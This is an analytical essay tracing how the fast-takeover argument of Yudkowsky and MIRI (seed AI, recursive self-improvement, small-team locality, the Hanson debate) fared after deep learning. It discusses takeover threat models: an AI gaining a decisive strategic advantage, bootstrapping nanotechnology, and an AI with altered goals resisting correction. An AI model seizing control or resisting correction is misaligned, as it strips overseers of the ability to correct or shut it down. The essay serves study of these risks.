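# What the original fast-takeover proponents revised after deep learning, and what they kept

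## The seed-AI picture of the 2000s

Fast takeover is a hypothesis about what would follow the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Its proponents expect an early AGI to quickly become a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and then to take control of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, developed the best-known version in the 2000s at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he helped found in 2000 that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his version, a few programmers write an initial program that can understand and rewrite its own design.

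AI then advanced by another route, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. Researchers got their best results this way from about 2012, and by the 2020s the strongest systems came from companies that spent billions of dollars on them. Yudkowsky still concludes that a superintelligence built by anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Whether he can still reach that conclusion depends on his original argument, which was more detailed, and in places more cautious, than its reputation suggests.

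### I. J. Good's argument

The idea is older than the institute. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and to the statistician I. J. Good, who described a mechanism in 1959. Good gave his fullest statement in a 1965 paper. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces its core passage, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

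Good added a condition, often omitted from later quotations, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, and that human survival depended on building it early.

The logic of Good's argument is the same whether a round of redesign takes a week or thirty years. The argument also does not settle whether one laboratory or a whole industry would own the improving machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected the machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry". Yudkowsky added the hand-written program at the centre of the later picture, so the success of neural networks did not weaken Good's original argument.

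### Seed AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) warned that AIs might pass far beyond the human level "very quickly by the standards of human timescales". He concluded that no safety measure should depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a measure might work well at first but would fail later.

Yudkowsky (2002) then set out a theory of how to build a seed AI in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a long chapter that appeared in print in 2007. He defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI improves AI, and the improved AI makes the next improvement. Programmers would begin with primitive subsystems for functions such as sensing, forming concepts and deliberating, which would already fit together as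 a complete but feeble mind. At first, the mind could help only with small parts of itself for which the programmers had supplied a clear measure of performance. As it improved, it would understand larger parts, and eventually it could redesign the whole.

Yudkowsky wrote that seed AI yields benefits only once there is some general intelligence to use, and he called the first working system "a heroic feat in itself". He expected rapid progress afterwards because a machine could have something like a sense organ for code, where human programmers have to reason abstractly, and because it could absorb new hardware. The human line took about five million years to get a sixfold increase in prefrontal brain capacity. He calculated that computing power, doubling every eighteen months, would grow sixfold in 3.9 years.

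All of this assumes that the intelligence sits in a program that someone wrote. The instructions in such a program are explicit, so a programmer, or a clever enough AI, can find the part that stores memories and replace it with a better one. A neural network instead consists of many simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers write a training procedure that feeds the network examples, measures its errors and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce them. The resulting skill lies in the weights, which nobody wrote. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started, defines a seed AI as an AGI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. That definition fits a trained network badly, because the source code contains little of the skill and the weights are not a readable design. An AI could still help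 to design its successor, but the successor would need its own training.

### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

The picture got its hardest examination in late 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller, and a transcript of their in-person debate at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011.

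Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve the tools again, and keep the gains to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers suited this kind of mutual improvement. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it never came to dominate any industry, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a big community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the main difference, which was that Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains, whereas an AI would be rewriting the algorithms it thinks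 with.

They disagreed about speed, but mainly about locality, the claim that one project, not the whole economy, makes the jump and keeps the gains. Writers on the subject now call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Yudkowsky called a fast, local jump to far-superhuman ability FOOM, and defined it in a post titled "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December 2008. Fast meant "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting AI would be "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and could quickly make advances that would take people decades.

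Ten days later, in "What I Think, If Not Why", he listed his positions without defending them and was less specific about timing. He supposed that a self-improving AI has some natural maximum speed. A fast processor of the day ran through about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He considered this a narrow window, so a process with no reason to run on a human timescale would probably look fast to a human if it happened at all. He expected the process to take "weeks or hours", but wrote that a FOOM lasting two years "will still carry the weight of the argument". His case for worrying could therefore still hold if his estimate was wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

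Hanson saw a problem with the concession. If the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that the jump would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". This seems a fair reply for a small project that nobody is watching, but it is weaker for a widely watched one. The slower the takeoff, the more the argument has to explain why outsiders would fail to interfere.

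In another 2008 exchange, Hanson estimated that an AI growing from unimportant to world-conquering within about a week would have to increase its capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude, far beyond anything that growth economists or most AI researchers would predict. Yudkowsky rejected the figure and suggested "some number of years" to bring the AI up to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. His picture therefore allowed for years of gradual progress before the FOOM. It was much less compatible with years of progress close to the human level, because he placed the critical point at, or probably well before, the stage at which an AI could write its own textbooks on AI theory.

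In 2011 Hanson granted that Yudkowsky might be right about the scenario and that some people should work on the possibility. He never called it impossible, and said that they disagreed about how likely it was.

### Seven claims

The 2002 chapter and the posts and transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky contain at least seven claims that a person could accept or reject separately.

1. A small team builds the first AGI. In 2011 Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for a group much like the AGI projects of the day, which finds some new deep insights, combines them with published ones, and works privately until its AI can reprogram itself.
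2. People design the architecture by hand, from an understanding of how intelligence works. Yudkowsky was correspondingly sceptical of neural networks.
3. Self-improvement is the engine. Past a certain point each gain in ability makes the next gain easier, through a feedback loop that he believed earlier history did not contain.
4. The human range, the span of ability between the least and the most capable people, is narrow. Yudkowsky had already described the differences between people as surface variation on a vast shared store of complexity. An AI on its way up would cross the range quickly, from "village idiot" to "Einstein" in the terms of his well-known chart.
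5. Takeover comes soon afterwards. The AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world against all opposition. In 2008 he thought it might begin by ordering custom proteins over the Internet and go on to build molecular nanotechnology.
6. The right goals are hard to instil. Yudkowsky spoke of "Friendly AI"; the usual word now is alignment, making an AI's goals and conduct what its makers intend, including in situations they did not test. He held that a sentence such as "make people happy" cannot specify the goals and that testing cannot guarantee they have taken hold.
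7. There is one chance. In what he called the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI whose values may drift as it modifies itself haphazardly. It then becomes able to modify itself reliably, and from that moment its values stay fixed forever.

A person could stop believing that the AI would be built in a basement and designed by hand, and still fear a takeover, so long as some AI gets far enough ahead of everyone who might oppose it. But the claim that people have only one chance to give an AI the right goals depends on a takeover, because people can correct its goals for as long as they can switch it off.

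Hand design was part of Yudkowsky's remedy as well as his forecast. He wanted an AI whose goals were guaranteed to survive a billion successive modifications, and only people who deeply understood the design could hope to provide that guarantee. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected that a small group that had to solve this harder problem first was unlikely to reach AGI before others. Yudkowsky replied that good goals can't be added afterwards as a separate module, and that working on them is AGI research with most of the possible designs already ruled out as unstable. If Yudkowsky was right, Legg's objection is more a reason for alarm than evidence of an error in Yudkowsky's approach, because groups that skip the harder problem are likely to finish first.

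Few people held every view on the list. Nate Soares, who joined the institute in the following decade and came to lead it, adopted the picture and later restated much of it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both of the institute, were milder than Yudkowsky, writing that human-level AI might lead "fairly rapidly" to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom shared part of the picture. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term and argued that a fast takeoff was a serious possibility, but it treated seed AI as one of several routes, along with emulating human brains.

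### Retracted, de-emphasised, replaced, kept

Four things could have happened to each old claim since then, and each requires different evidence. A claim counts as retracted if a proponent has said it was wrong, in a datable statement that identifies the claim. An admission of surprise at how AI turned out counts only if it is clear which belief the surprise overturned.

A claim is de-emphasised when its proponents no longer rely on it, as shown by a later, full statement of the case for danger that reaches the conclusion without it. Leaving a claim out of a short interview shows very little, and leaving it out of even a whole book is not a retraction, since authors omit things they still believe. A claim is replaced when its proponents now use a different claim to support the same step in the argument. An example would be someone who used to explain a sudden jump by self-rewriting code and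 now explains it by something else. This requires evidence both that they make the new claim and that it supports the same step. A claim is kept only if someone has asserted it again after seeing what deep learning could do, so a sentence from 2008 that nobody has withdrawn is not enough.

Yudkowsky retracted his early work some years before neural networks began to outperform other methods, so deep learning was not the reason. He had come to regard everything he wrote up to 2002 as obsolete, and no longer thought the theory in *Levels of Organization* was useful for building an AI. But he still expected a FOOM when he went into the debate with Hanson.

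## A small team that writes AGI from insight

Yudkowsky thought a small team could build the first AGI because he believed the main obstacle was that nobody knew how intelligence works. If so, the first few people to find out could write the program, and a richer competitor who had not found out would gain little from extra programmers or computers. But if AGI mostly takes computing power, data and a lot of engineering, the richer competitor should win.

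In May 2000, the year he helped to found the institute, Yudkowsky (2000) told a mailing list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" and released *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a long document on how to build a seed AI. By April 2001 he had revised *The Plan to Singularity*, his strategy document, so that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which might allow people to build one "using fewer resources than previously thought". The older strategies would remain as a fallback if the problem proved harder.

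Yudkowsky explained why a little understanding could be worth so much in "Cascades, Cycles, Insight . . .", a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson. He used "insight" to mean a piece of abstract knowledge that opens up a huge set of problems at once, as Newton's calculus did. Whoever has it can skip most of the trial and error that everyone else has to do.

On this view, a team's ability matters far more than its size, and Yudkowsky's standard for ability was very high. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he recalled a man, apparently with a master's degree in chemistry, who was eager to start on Friendly AI but who Yudkowsky thought "didn't have a hope". Other people who wanted to build AGI also had small teams in mind. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), Ben Goertzel, who ran his own AGI project, considered whether he needed something like the Manhattan Project and concluded that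 reasonably fast progress required about ten of the right people working full-time on AI development, plus around five great programmers.

The institute meant to assemble such a team itself. Yudkowsky planned to attend a 2011 conference on AGI at Google to make the connections he would need, according to notes from that February published by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (2011). In 2012 the institute set out its recruiting plan in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, though it granted that a team of its own might not be the best route. It wanted "superhero mathematicians" with the ability of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also had to be altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational, and committed enough to turn down hedge funds and Google. They had to be trustworthy because most of the work would concern AI architectures, which could become more dangerous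 if less careful people got hold of them.

The institute feared that almost no such people existed. It therefore proposed to find people with the mathematical ability, train them in rationality and AI risk, and try out the best candidates for three months. At the time it had less than $1 million a year in funding. One reader of the plan noticed that the team seemed to have room for only one philosophical thinker, and asked who would catch that person's mistakes. The reader thought that being unable to recruit a second would be reason enough not to build the team.

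### The 2013 strategy conversation

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director of what was by then MIRI, discussed their strategy with three critics. Holden Karnofsky co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell. Jacob Steinhardt was a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei was a biophysicist there who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI published a post summarising their disagreements (MIRI 2014) and a 62-page edited transcript (MIRI 2014).

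Yudkowsky argued that civilisation was not dealing with Friendly AI and he did not expect it to start, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of approaching another AGI project decades later with results that would make its AI safe, because he thought the builders had to design for safety from the beginning. The work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but it required a project far more worried about the danger than any that then existed.

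Muehlhauser made two concessions that together seriously weakened the plan. He said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is very different from what a safety-minded team would build. He also said that people often asked how a non-profit team could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, and he called this "quite a reasonable objection". Legg had raised the same objection in 2008, that MIRI was proposing to take a slower route and still finish first. Yudkowsky answered that he did not really think in those terms, and that he saw the problem and tried to pull resources towards it. That explains why he was working on the problem, but it gives no reason to expect his team to finish first.

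Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too hard a problem for any team that Yudkowsky picked and trained. He wanted it to become an academic field like string theory, with a large, decentralised community of brilliant people. Yudkowsky found this attractive but could not see how humanity would survive it. He estimated that only about 10 percent of the work concerned the AI's goals, and that the other 90 percent was building the rest of the AI to an unusually rigorous standard. He thought that if everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI, somebody would probably have known how to build a dangerous one five years earlier. This argument for secrecy gives a reason to want a small, careful team to win, but it does not show that small teams are better at discovery.

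The critics also asked what Yudkowsky had that good academics lacked. He replied that people who proposed designs for Friendly AI did not attack their own ideas the way computer security experts learn to. He had discarded about ten of his own theories before he wrote *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and he now thought that one was bad too. Karnofsky thought people had not yet taken the subject seriously and would get much smarter about it once it had some standing. Amodei objected that Yudkowsky's reasoning was circular, since all the evidence of special skill came from his own field.

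Yudkowsky then said that he had no theory of why he was special, only the observation that nobody else was doing the work. If the National Security Agency revealed the next day that it had a far more advanced Friendly AI project, he would conclude that he had been wrong about that. By 2013 he was defending the small team mostly by arguing that there was no alternative. This is a weaker basis than the confidence of 2000, and it could stop being true as soon as other people took an interest.

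They also differed over where advanced AI would come from. Amodei supposed that Google might build a broad vision system with abilities similar to the human visual cortex's within ten or twenty years, then sell it for use in aircraft and robots. Yudkowsky expected commercial AIs to "stay well below human levels of abstraction" and doubted that a smooth path led from them to superintelligence. He could believe that software might watch someone rename a few variables and offer to rename the rest, but he thought it much harder for an AI that had never heard of video games to watch a person play *Super Mario Bros.* and work out that the player wanted to survive.

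Commercial language models now write whole programs and can explain what a video game player is trying to do. The strict version of Yudkowsky's test is still hard to apply, because the models' training data certainly included material about video games. Yudkowsky was wrong about the level of abstraction in commercial products, and Amodei's guess that a large company would build and sell the important systems was much closer to what happened.

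### Hanson's account of leads

Hanson answered the insight claim with the example of Engelbart, who had the key ideas early but lacked the many small ones that a large community builds up. In the posts that he and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson added that it would probably have made little difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen modern tools demonstrated.

Hanson also listed what makes the best competitor in a race much better than the rest. One factor was "lumpy design", meaning that the more quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, the further apart competitors end up. Yudkowsky's claim about insight implies that the design of an AGI is extremely lumpy. Leads also grow when competitors have very different resources, and when one win helps a competitor win again. They shrink when information leaks, and when competitors share standards, need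 inputs from each other, or own shares in each other. At the origin of life, our form of life seems to have eliminated every other. Hanson thought the spread of farming and of industry had been less one-sided mainly because information leaked more, helped by shared standards.

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own, though he and Hanson disagreed about how the race would go. He thought leads would be larger when competitors' designs differ more, and when a competitor can quickly use its output to make its next improvement. He believed that such factors, along with the advantage from past wins, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson did not see why AIs should gain more from past wins than human teams with good tools.

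### What the companies built

Large companies, or start-ups backed by large companies, built the systems that came closest to AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that its GPT-4 model had cost more than $100 million to train. That is over a hundred times the funding Yudkowsky's institute received in 2012. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky had guessed that prominent AI researchers might get a $100 million project if they went to politicians together and talked about terrorism. That sum would not have covered GPT-4's training, and the leading companies have since built much larger data centres.

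Insight still mattered, as the transformer showed. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published this neural network design in 2017, and nearly all later language models use some version of it. A small group had an idea that opened up a large set of problems, much as Yudkowsky's account of insight would suggest. But because they published it, OpenAI and others could build on it. Developing the idea cost much less than exploiting it, so most of the advantage went to organisations that could afford very large training runs.

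Companies that kept their methods secret did not stay ahead for long either. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing its design, and rivals took about a year to roughly match it. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced a model that reasons at length before it answers, again without publishing the full method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later and let anyone download it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each led the field at some point, but none has gained lasting control of it.

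Most of the conditions on Hanson's list that shrink leads are present. Researchers move between companies, many companies buy chips from the same supplier, and some own shares in others. The companies also train networks that are broadly similar, in broadly similar ways. Yudkowsky had added to the list that leads would be larger if competitors' designs differed more, so his addition counts against locality here. The gap in resources favors locality, but it is mainly between the few leading companies and everyone else. It helps explain why a team like MIRI's could not compete, but does much less to explain how one leader could pull away from the others.

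Hanson's picture does not fit perfectly, because companies use one general method to train a single model that can write, program and answer questions in many fields. Someone who expected ability to build up tool by tool might have predicted many separate systems, each with its own specialised knowledge. Yudkowsky was closer to right in expecting so much ability to come from one design.

How much these short leads count against locality depends on the speed of the takeoff. If an AI could go from roughly human-level to far superhuman in a few weeks, a project four months ahead would finish before anyone caught up. If the process took two years, rivals four months behind would reach most stages before the leader finished. The record of the 2020s is therefore strong evidence against a slow, local takeoff, but little evidence against a sudden one. Anyone who still expects a single project to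 take over now has to assume a fast takeoff, whereas Yudkowsky said in 2008 that his argument would hold even if the process took two years.

### What remains of the insight claim

MIRI no longer plans to build AGI. By 2024 it had moved its main effort from technical research to persuading the public and governments that the development of superintelligence must stop. Giving up its own plan did not mean retracting the forecast, since MIRI's leaders could still believe that some other small team might succeed.

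Yudkowsky has changed his view of who is likely to build the dangerous system, from a small team to companies. In a 2023 TED talk, he expected it to come from "the companies rushing headlong to scale AI". He also offered what he called a wild guess, that something smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". This guess keeps the idea that very few large insights are missing, but in a weaker form, because it allows that none are missing and that the companies need only keep scaling.

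He also still thinks better understanding can substitute for hardware. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for a legal limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, which governments would lower as training methods became more efficient. This fits his remark in the 2013 conversation that the algorithms of the time would worry him much more on "a moon-sized computer". On this view, enough hardware can make up for poor understanding, and a superintelligence built with enough understanding might need far less hardware than companies use today.

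Some evidence supports this. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence does not inherently require a data centre. Ordinary improvements in method also let developers train a model as capable as the original GPT-4 with far fewer resources than OpenAI needed.

But a design that needs little computing power to run may take an enormous search to find. Evolution needed such a search to produce the brain, and AI companies use much of their computing power on experiments that show which ideas work at scale. The gains in efficiency also seem to come from many modest improvements by many people, as Hanson expected. If another idea as important as the transformer exists, the companies with the most researchers and the largest clusters are well placed to find it and best placed to use it.

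The remaining claim is that a few more insights, whoever finds them, could make AI much more capable on the same hardware, or make dangerous AI possible on much less. This is a reason to think that a leading company could make a sudden advance, and that limits on large data centres might not work forever. It lends little support to the original worry that a handful of people working alone would build the first AGI.

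The guess about breakthroughs is hard to test. It includes zero, so reaching superintelligence by scaling alone would not count against it. Several more advances as large as the transformer without superintelligence would count against it, but people would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an advance of that size. They might already disagree about whether models that reason before they answer qualify.

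The hardware claim would look weaker if efficiency gains ran out while AI was still well short of superintelligence, or if each new method worked only on the largest clusters. To support the original small-team claim, a small group with modest hardware would have to overtake the leading companies and stay ahead. DeepSeek falls far short of that. It spent less than its American rivals, but it used thousands of advanced chips, drew on extensive published work, and caught up with OpenAI's earlier model without taking a lasting lead.

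## Hand-designed architectures and the scepticism about neural networks

A small team that understood intelligence would still have to write the program, and Yudkowsky had a design in mind. *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a mailing-list post, describes the two camps into which people outside the field often divided AI. Classical, or symbolic, AI applies the rules of abstract thought to symbols that already carry meaning. Connectionism, the school behind neural networks, starts from the idea that nobody can explicitly program intelligence. Yudkowsky's own design kept the explicit programming but rejected the ready-made symbols.

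### The design of 2002

Yudkowsky blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain all of intelligence. He thought a mind was more like a body, whose organs do different jobs and depend on one another. His design had five levels, each built from the one below.

1. Code is the program itself, together with the hardware that runs it.
2. Sensory modalities, such as vision, pick out features in what the mind perceives. They can also work in reverse and produce a mental image.
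3. Concepts are patterns that the mind learns from sensory experience and can impose on a mental image.
4. Thoughts combine concepts into structures, much as sentences combine words.
5. Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts that works towards an explanation, a prediction or a plan.

Yudkowsky illustrated the middle levels by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with smooth edges. His mind had to take the shape and not the colour from "triangular", turn a flat shape into a solid one, and round off the edges because sharp glass cuts people. He estimated that this took less than a second. A typical symbolic program stored "light bulb" as a bare label linked to other labels, so it had no shape or material to work on. Yudkowsky compared the designers of such programs to people who do not know how addition works and try to store every answer, which would take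 eighteen billion billion entries for pairs of 32-bit numbers.

Yudkowsky thought somewhat better of neural networks. He granted that people could train them on any problem that was smooth enough for the computing power available, and that they might help with the first stages of a larger system. But he called them "generically intelligent" rather than generally intelligent, and considered them no substitute for the whole design. He rejected early enthusiasts' claim that their networks used the same parallel architecture as the human brain, saying that they should have claimed an earthworm's brain at most, and that even this would have been wrong.

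His condition about computing power mattered a great deal. Companies later trained networks with vastly more of it, and the networks acquired abilities that he had expected programmers to build in. An image generator will now draw a triangular light bulb on request, though nobody wrote a routine for combining the two concepts. This is strong evidence against the belief that people would first have to work out the parts of a mind and then design them. His list of those parts could still be right, because training may produce something like concepts inside the network.

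### Goals the AI could inspect

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) had already described a goal system for such a mind. The AI would have a top-level goal, Friendliness, and would want anything else only as a means to it. If it was fetching a tool to repair a machine and learned that the machine worked, it would no longer want the tool. Human beings often come to value a means for its own sake. Yudkowsky wanted to rule this out in an AI, because one that valued power for its own sake would keep seeking power even when doing so no longer helped anyone.

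The programmers might state the top-level goal badly, so the AI would treat their statements as evidence about a goal it was still uncertain of. If they said "we got that wrong", it would take this as useful information and not a threat. It would also understand that people with certain intentions had written it and sometimes made mistakes. If a typing error had altered its goals, it would recognise the error and want to repair it. An AI without this understanding would simply have the altered goals, and might resist anyone who tried to change them back.

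All of this requires an AI that understands its own code. In the 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky described how that understanding might develop. At first the AI could rearrange code without changing the underlying method, as a compiler does to make programs faster. Later it would understand what a piece of code was for, and recognise when two different pieces did the same job. His closest example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could modify themselves. He complained that other researchers had treated it as a failed theory and hardly reused its methods.

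An AI that knew enough to replace one of its parts with a better one would also know enough to check that the replacement left its goals intact. If it wanted to help people, it would have a reason to check, because it could foresee that a version of itself with other goals might not help them. Self-improvement and safety therefore both required a design whose parts the AI and its programmers could read, which a trained network does not offer.

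Yudkowsky never built a working system on this plan, so nobody knows whether its parts would have worked together. The plan also left a very hard step undone. The programmers would have to start by making the AI care about what they meant, because otherwise it could not correct a flawed statement of its goals.

### "Logical or Connectionist AI?"

Yudkowsky's most quoted discussion of neural networks is "Logical or Connectionist AI?", a blog post he wrote on 17 November 2008, five days after Hanson opened their debate. When people outside the field heard that Yudkowsky worked on AI, they would ask whether he built neural networks or expert systems, and he objected to the question. MinibearRex (2012), reintroducing the post to LessWrong readers in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, fairly summarised its point as being that the two approaches are just two of many possible designs.

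He told the history of networks to show there was nothing mystical about them. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 multiplied its inputs by weights, added up the results and gave a yes-or-no answer. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that it could not learn even the rule "one or the other but not both". Networks with more layers could represent the rule, but nobody knew how to train them until researchers found backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how each weight affects the error. Repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error is called gradient descent.

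Yudkowsky found backpropagation so obvious in hindsight that he would have guessed it took a few hours to discover, or three days at most. By his count it took seventeen years. He concluded that people should not put off the theory of Friendly AI on the grounds that AI was thirty years away.

In one respect he preferred networks to symbolic programs, because a network did more of the real cognitive work on the computer, where he could examine it, whereas a symbolic program relied on a person to type in the facts. He objected to how networks were marketed. Enthusiasts argued that networks must be the answer because symbolic AI had failed, and he replied that ten thousand failures do not show what will work. Networks had not produced real AI in thirty years either, but he did not think that this alone supported any particular conclusion.

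The post therefore contains no prediction that neural networks would fail. The only approach he rejected outright was traditional symbolic AI, which he did not expect to produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. But he expressed no hope for neural networks either, and in the comments he called himself "no fan of neurons". In an earlier post he had mocked people who presented them as a new idea decades after their invention.

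Yudkowsky was blunter in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a December 2008 post from his debate with Hanson. He recalled a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky had told him that it is bad not to know how your AI works, and that even someone who could build an AI that way would have no grounds to expect a good outcome. This objection is about safety, and it would apply even if neural networks worked very well.

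### Mathematics for a self-modifying agent

MIRI spent the following years on mathematics rather than a detailed design. One of its main questions, which came directly from the early goal system, was how an AI can be sure that its rewritten self will keep its goals. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", their term for a series of agents in which each version approves the next.

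Suppose that an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action serves its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee each of the successor's actions, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves in T is true. For every statement φ, the agent must therefore be able to prove in T:

*If T proves φ, then φ is true.*

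In a theorem published in 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that if T proves this sentence for some φ, then T also proves φ itself. So T cannot give the guarantee for every statement without also proving every statement, including that 0 = 1, which would make its proofs worthless. The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system than T, but then each generation must use a weaker system than the one before it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this problem but no fully satisfactory one.

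Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out a wider programme in MIRI's 2014 research agenda. They asked how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to check. They also wanted an agent that could reason about a world that contains it, and one that would let people correct it or shut it down.

They intended most of this to apply to any highly capable agent, however people built it. Soares defended the approach in 2015 by arguing that if people could not say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, they did not yet understand it. He used chess as an example. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, decades before a computer beat the world champion.

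The questions about choice and uncertainty depend least on an AI's architecture. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improves them over time. It is far too slow for practical use, but it does not require a hand-written AI.

The work on successors depends much more on how the AI is built. The obstacle from Löb's theorem affects only an agent that relies on formal proofs to approve its successor. A language model does not decide this way, and a company that replaces one model with the next does not require a proof from the old one. The shutdown work falls somewhere in between. It describes an agent by a utility function, which scores each outcome by how strongly the agent prefers it, and researchers would have to test how well that describes a trained network.

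### Research for machine learning, and a search for an alternative

In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda in case AGI came from something like the machine learning of the time. Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch listed eight problems. One was to make a system detect when its training examples fit two different rules, so that a person could tell it which rule to follow. Another was to train an AI to help its overseers judge its work accurately. Both problems apply directly to current systems. But the agenda did not last, because by 2017 most of the four had left MIRI or stepped back from the work.

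MIRI then turned to a new programme, most of which it kept secret. In November 2018, Soares said in general terms that he wanted an alternative to gradient descent, built on new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent and suited to alignment from the start. It did not have to match existing methods in efficiency or ease of use, but it had to apply as broadly as gradient descent does. Like the designs of 2001 and 2002, it was meant to give people an AI they could understand. Unlike them, it was meant to replace deep learning, and Soares treated deep learning's breadth as something to match.

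In December 2020 MIRI announced that the programme had largely failed, and that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to continue it as the main effort. In the comments under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee gave a personal view that the mathematical work on agents had been a clear success at the time, since many of its ideas became basic to later discussions. The employee also thought that a large research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but produced essentially nothing. They were probably referring to the programme that MIRI gave up in 2020, and had the dates slightly wrong.

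### How Yudkowsky's view changed

Yudkowsky took some results in deep learning seriously long before he thought the method might get most of the way to AGI. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo, a program that combined neural networks with search, had beaten a professional Go player. He wrote on Facebook that this result, unlike chess computers and self-driving cars, was a sign that little time might remain.

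In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader called Yarrow recalled a Facebook discussion from 2015 or 2016 in which Yudkowsky said that deep learning was not the royal road to AGI. Yarrow also remembered him thinking that symbolic AI was more likely to get there. In January 2026, after finding the old Facebook comments, Yarrow added a note saying that some important details had been wrong and that readers should treat the recollection as unreliable. A similar account from 2023 placed the discussion between 2014 and 2017 and was more tentative about symbolic AI, but it may come from the same person, so it does little to confirm the story.

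Better evidence comes from written conversations that MIRI published in 2021, in which the researcher Richard Ngo questioned Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky granted that the progress of OpenAI's GPT models was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view of AI, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of it. But he was not convinced that enlarging the design to 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> weights and training it on 10<sup>13</sup> samples would be enough to match human performance. Ngo also asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky could not think of a particular prediction, and said that his model of the future was not supposed to produce them except in rare cases.

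Yudkowsky seems to have had similar doubts in early 2023. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a critique of one of his podcast interviews, interprets him as thinking that current approaches would not scale to AGI. Those approaches combined generative pretraining, in which a network learns to predict large amounts of data, with a small amount of training by reward.

In March 2023, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had been wrong about how far stacking more transformer layers would go. He had been saying that it would not lead all the way to AGI, and GPT-4 had already passed the point he expected the approach to reach. He also said that Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had taken scaling seriously earlier, had been more correct.

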